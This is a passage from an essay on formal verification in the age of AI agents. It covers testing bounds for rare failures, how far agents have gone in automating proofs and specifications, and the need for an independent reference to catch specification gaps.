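The best reply is to keep early errors small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Developers can start with tasks where a mistake does little harm, and can look for errors before deployment, as the STPA analysts did when they found engine-control flaws that later appeared in service.

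Testing can support only modest claims about rare events. If N independent attempts to cause a failure all fail, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of failure per attempt is about:

*3 ÷ N*

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. A limit of one in a million would take three million such attempts, similar to what the system will meet in use. For rarer failures, developers would have to rely on a proof and therefore on its specification.

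People also have to act on what they foresee, and in the engine case they did so only after two incidents in service. I think this objection is the hardest to answer for the most dangerous systems, but weak for a system that charges cars.

### When proofs become cheap

Kleppmann expected the specification to become the hard part, and simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified project takes 100 days, 80 for proofs and 20 for writing and validating the specification. If proofs become 40 times faster, they take two days and the specification accounts for 20 of the remaining 22, so speeding up proofs further could save at most two more days.

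Model checking has long worked this way because the computer does the proving. Rozier's team, for example, spent far longer preparing specifications and models than the computer spent checking them.

Recent projects suggest that much other verification is moving in the same direction. Philipp's agents proved 49,280 proof obligations, the conditions that a prover has to check. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, a person supervised the agents for about six hours, compared with roughly 240 hours for a junior developer doing comparable work by hand. Including time spent on review and preparing instructions, Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human time by a factor of 20 to 40. That estimate rests on one comparison, and for most of the modules the agents proved only that the code has no run-time errors.

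In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a small group of AI agents for five weeks. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design that went to a chip manufacturing run, and no person reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from machine-checked work.

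Large systems are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects, each with several interdependent modules, and 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent fully solved 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest projects. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building shared results that many proofs could use.

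*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that people still do most of the proof work on seL4, and that changes to the kernel create more of it. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, it once took about a person-year to re-verify seL4 after the team added one feature. These results date from February and August 2026, and agents have probably improved since. Proof already takes little effort for many self-contained programs, and the range of such programs is growing.

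### Whether specifications become cheap too

Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with modeling and specification, but there is now some evidence against this for software. In *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (Abu Nassar and Farchi, 2026), AI reviewed and refined a specification written in ordinary language with some mathematical notation. The paper reports much less effort and a correct program on the first attempt. *Specula* (2026) presents AI agents that write and check specifications of system code without human help.

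Checking a specification is harder than writing one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, but that software can catch many errors using examples. A specification should accept every correct answer and reject wrong ones.

Suppose a program must find the elements that two lists share. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the answer is 2, 3. An AI model wrote this specification, which expert reviewers rated as strong:

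*every element of the result is in both lists, and the result has no repeats*

The specification accepts 2, 3 and rejects 2, 3, 5, but it also accepts 2 alone and even an empty list, much as a drone that never takes off satisfies its fence rule. An automated check found the gap. The corrected version requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the evaluation, such checks found three mislabeled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which human reviewers had missed.

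Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, which exposed several errors that people had missed. Hickey has agents restate each theorem in simpler words, with a machine-checked proof that the original implies the restatement. Readers who rely on the restatement therefore cannot overestimate what the agents proved, though they may underestimate it.

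All these checks need a person or some other source that can supply the right answer. Philipp's agents wrote code for SSH, the remote login protocol, and put two inputs to a key calculation in the wrong order. Every proof obligation passed, because none covered the order. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The FrodoKEM code encoded messages correctly only for the smallest version of the scheme, and official test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

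There is no existing reference like OpenSSH from which to take a specification of harm. The nearest substitute is to ask people about single cases, which works well for small programs. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri describes, people judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time when they could approve or reject example tests, compared with 40 percent without them. Those developers could see at once whether an answer was right, but a patient or chatbot user may not know for months whether advice did harm, and by then the advice may have changed how they judge it.

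*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Its specification is unusually clean because a model's next word is a mathematical function of its internal numbers and the preceding text. A proof would show that the server computes this function correctly, but the output could still be dangerous advice.
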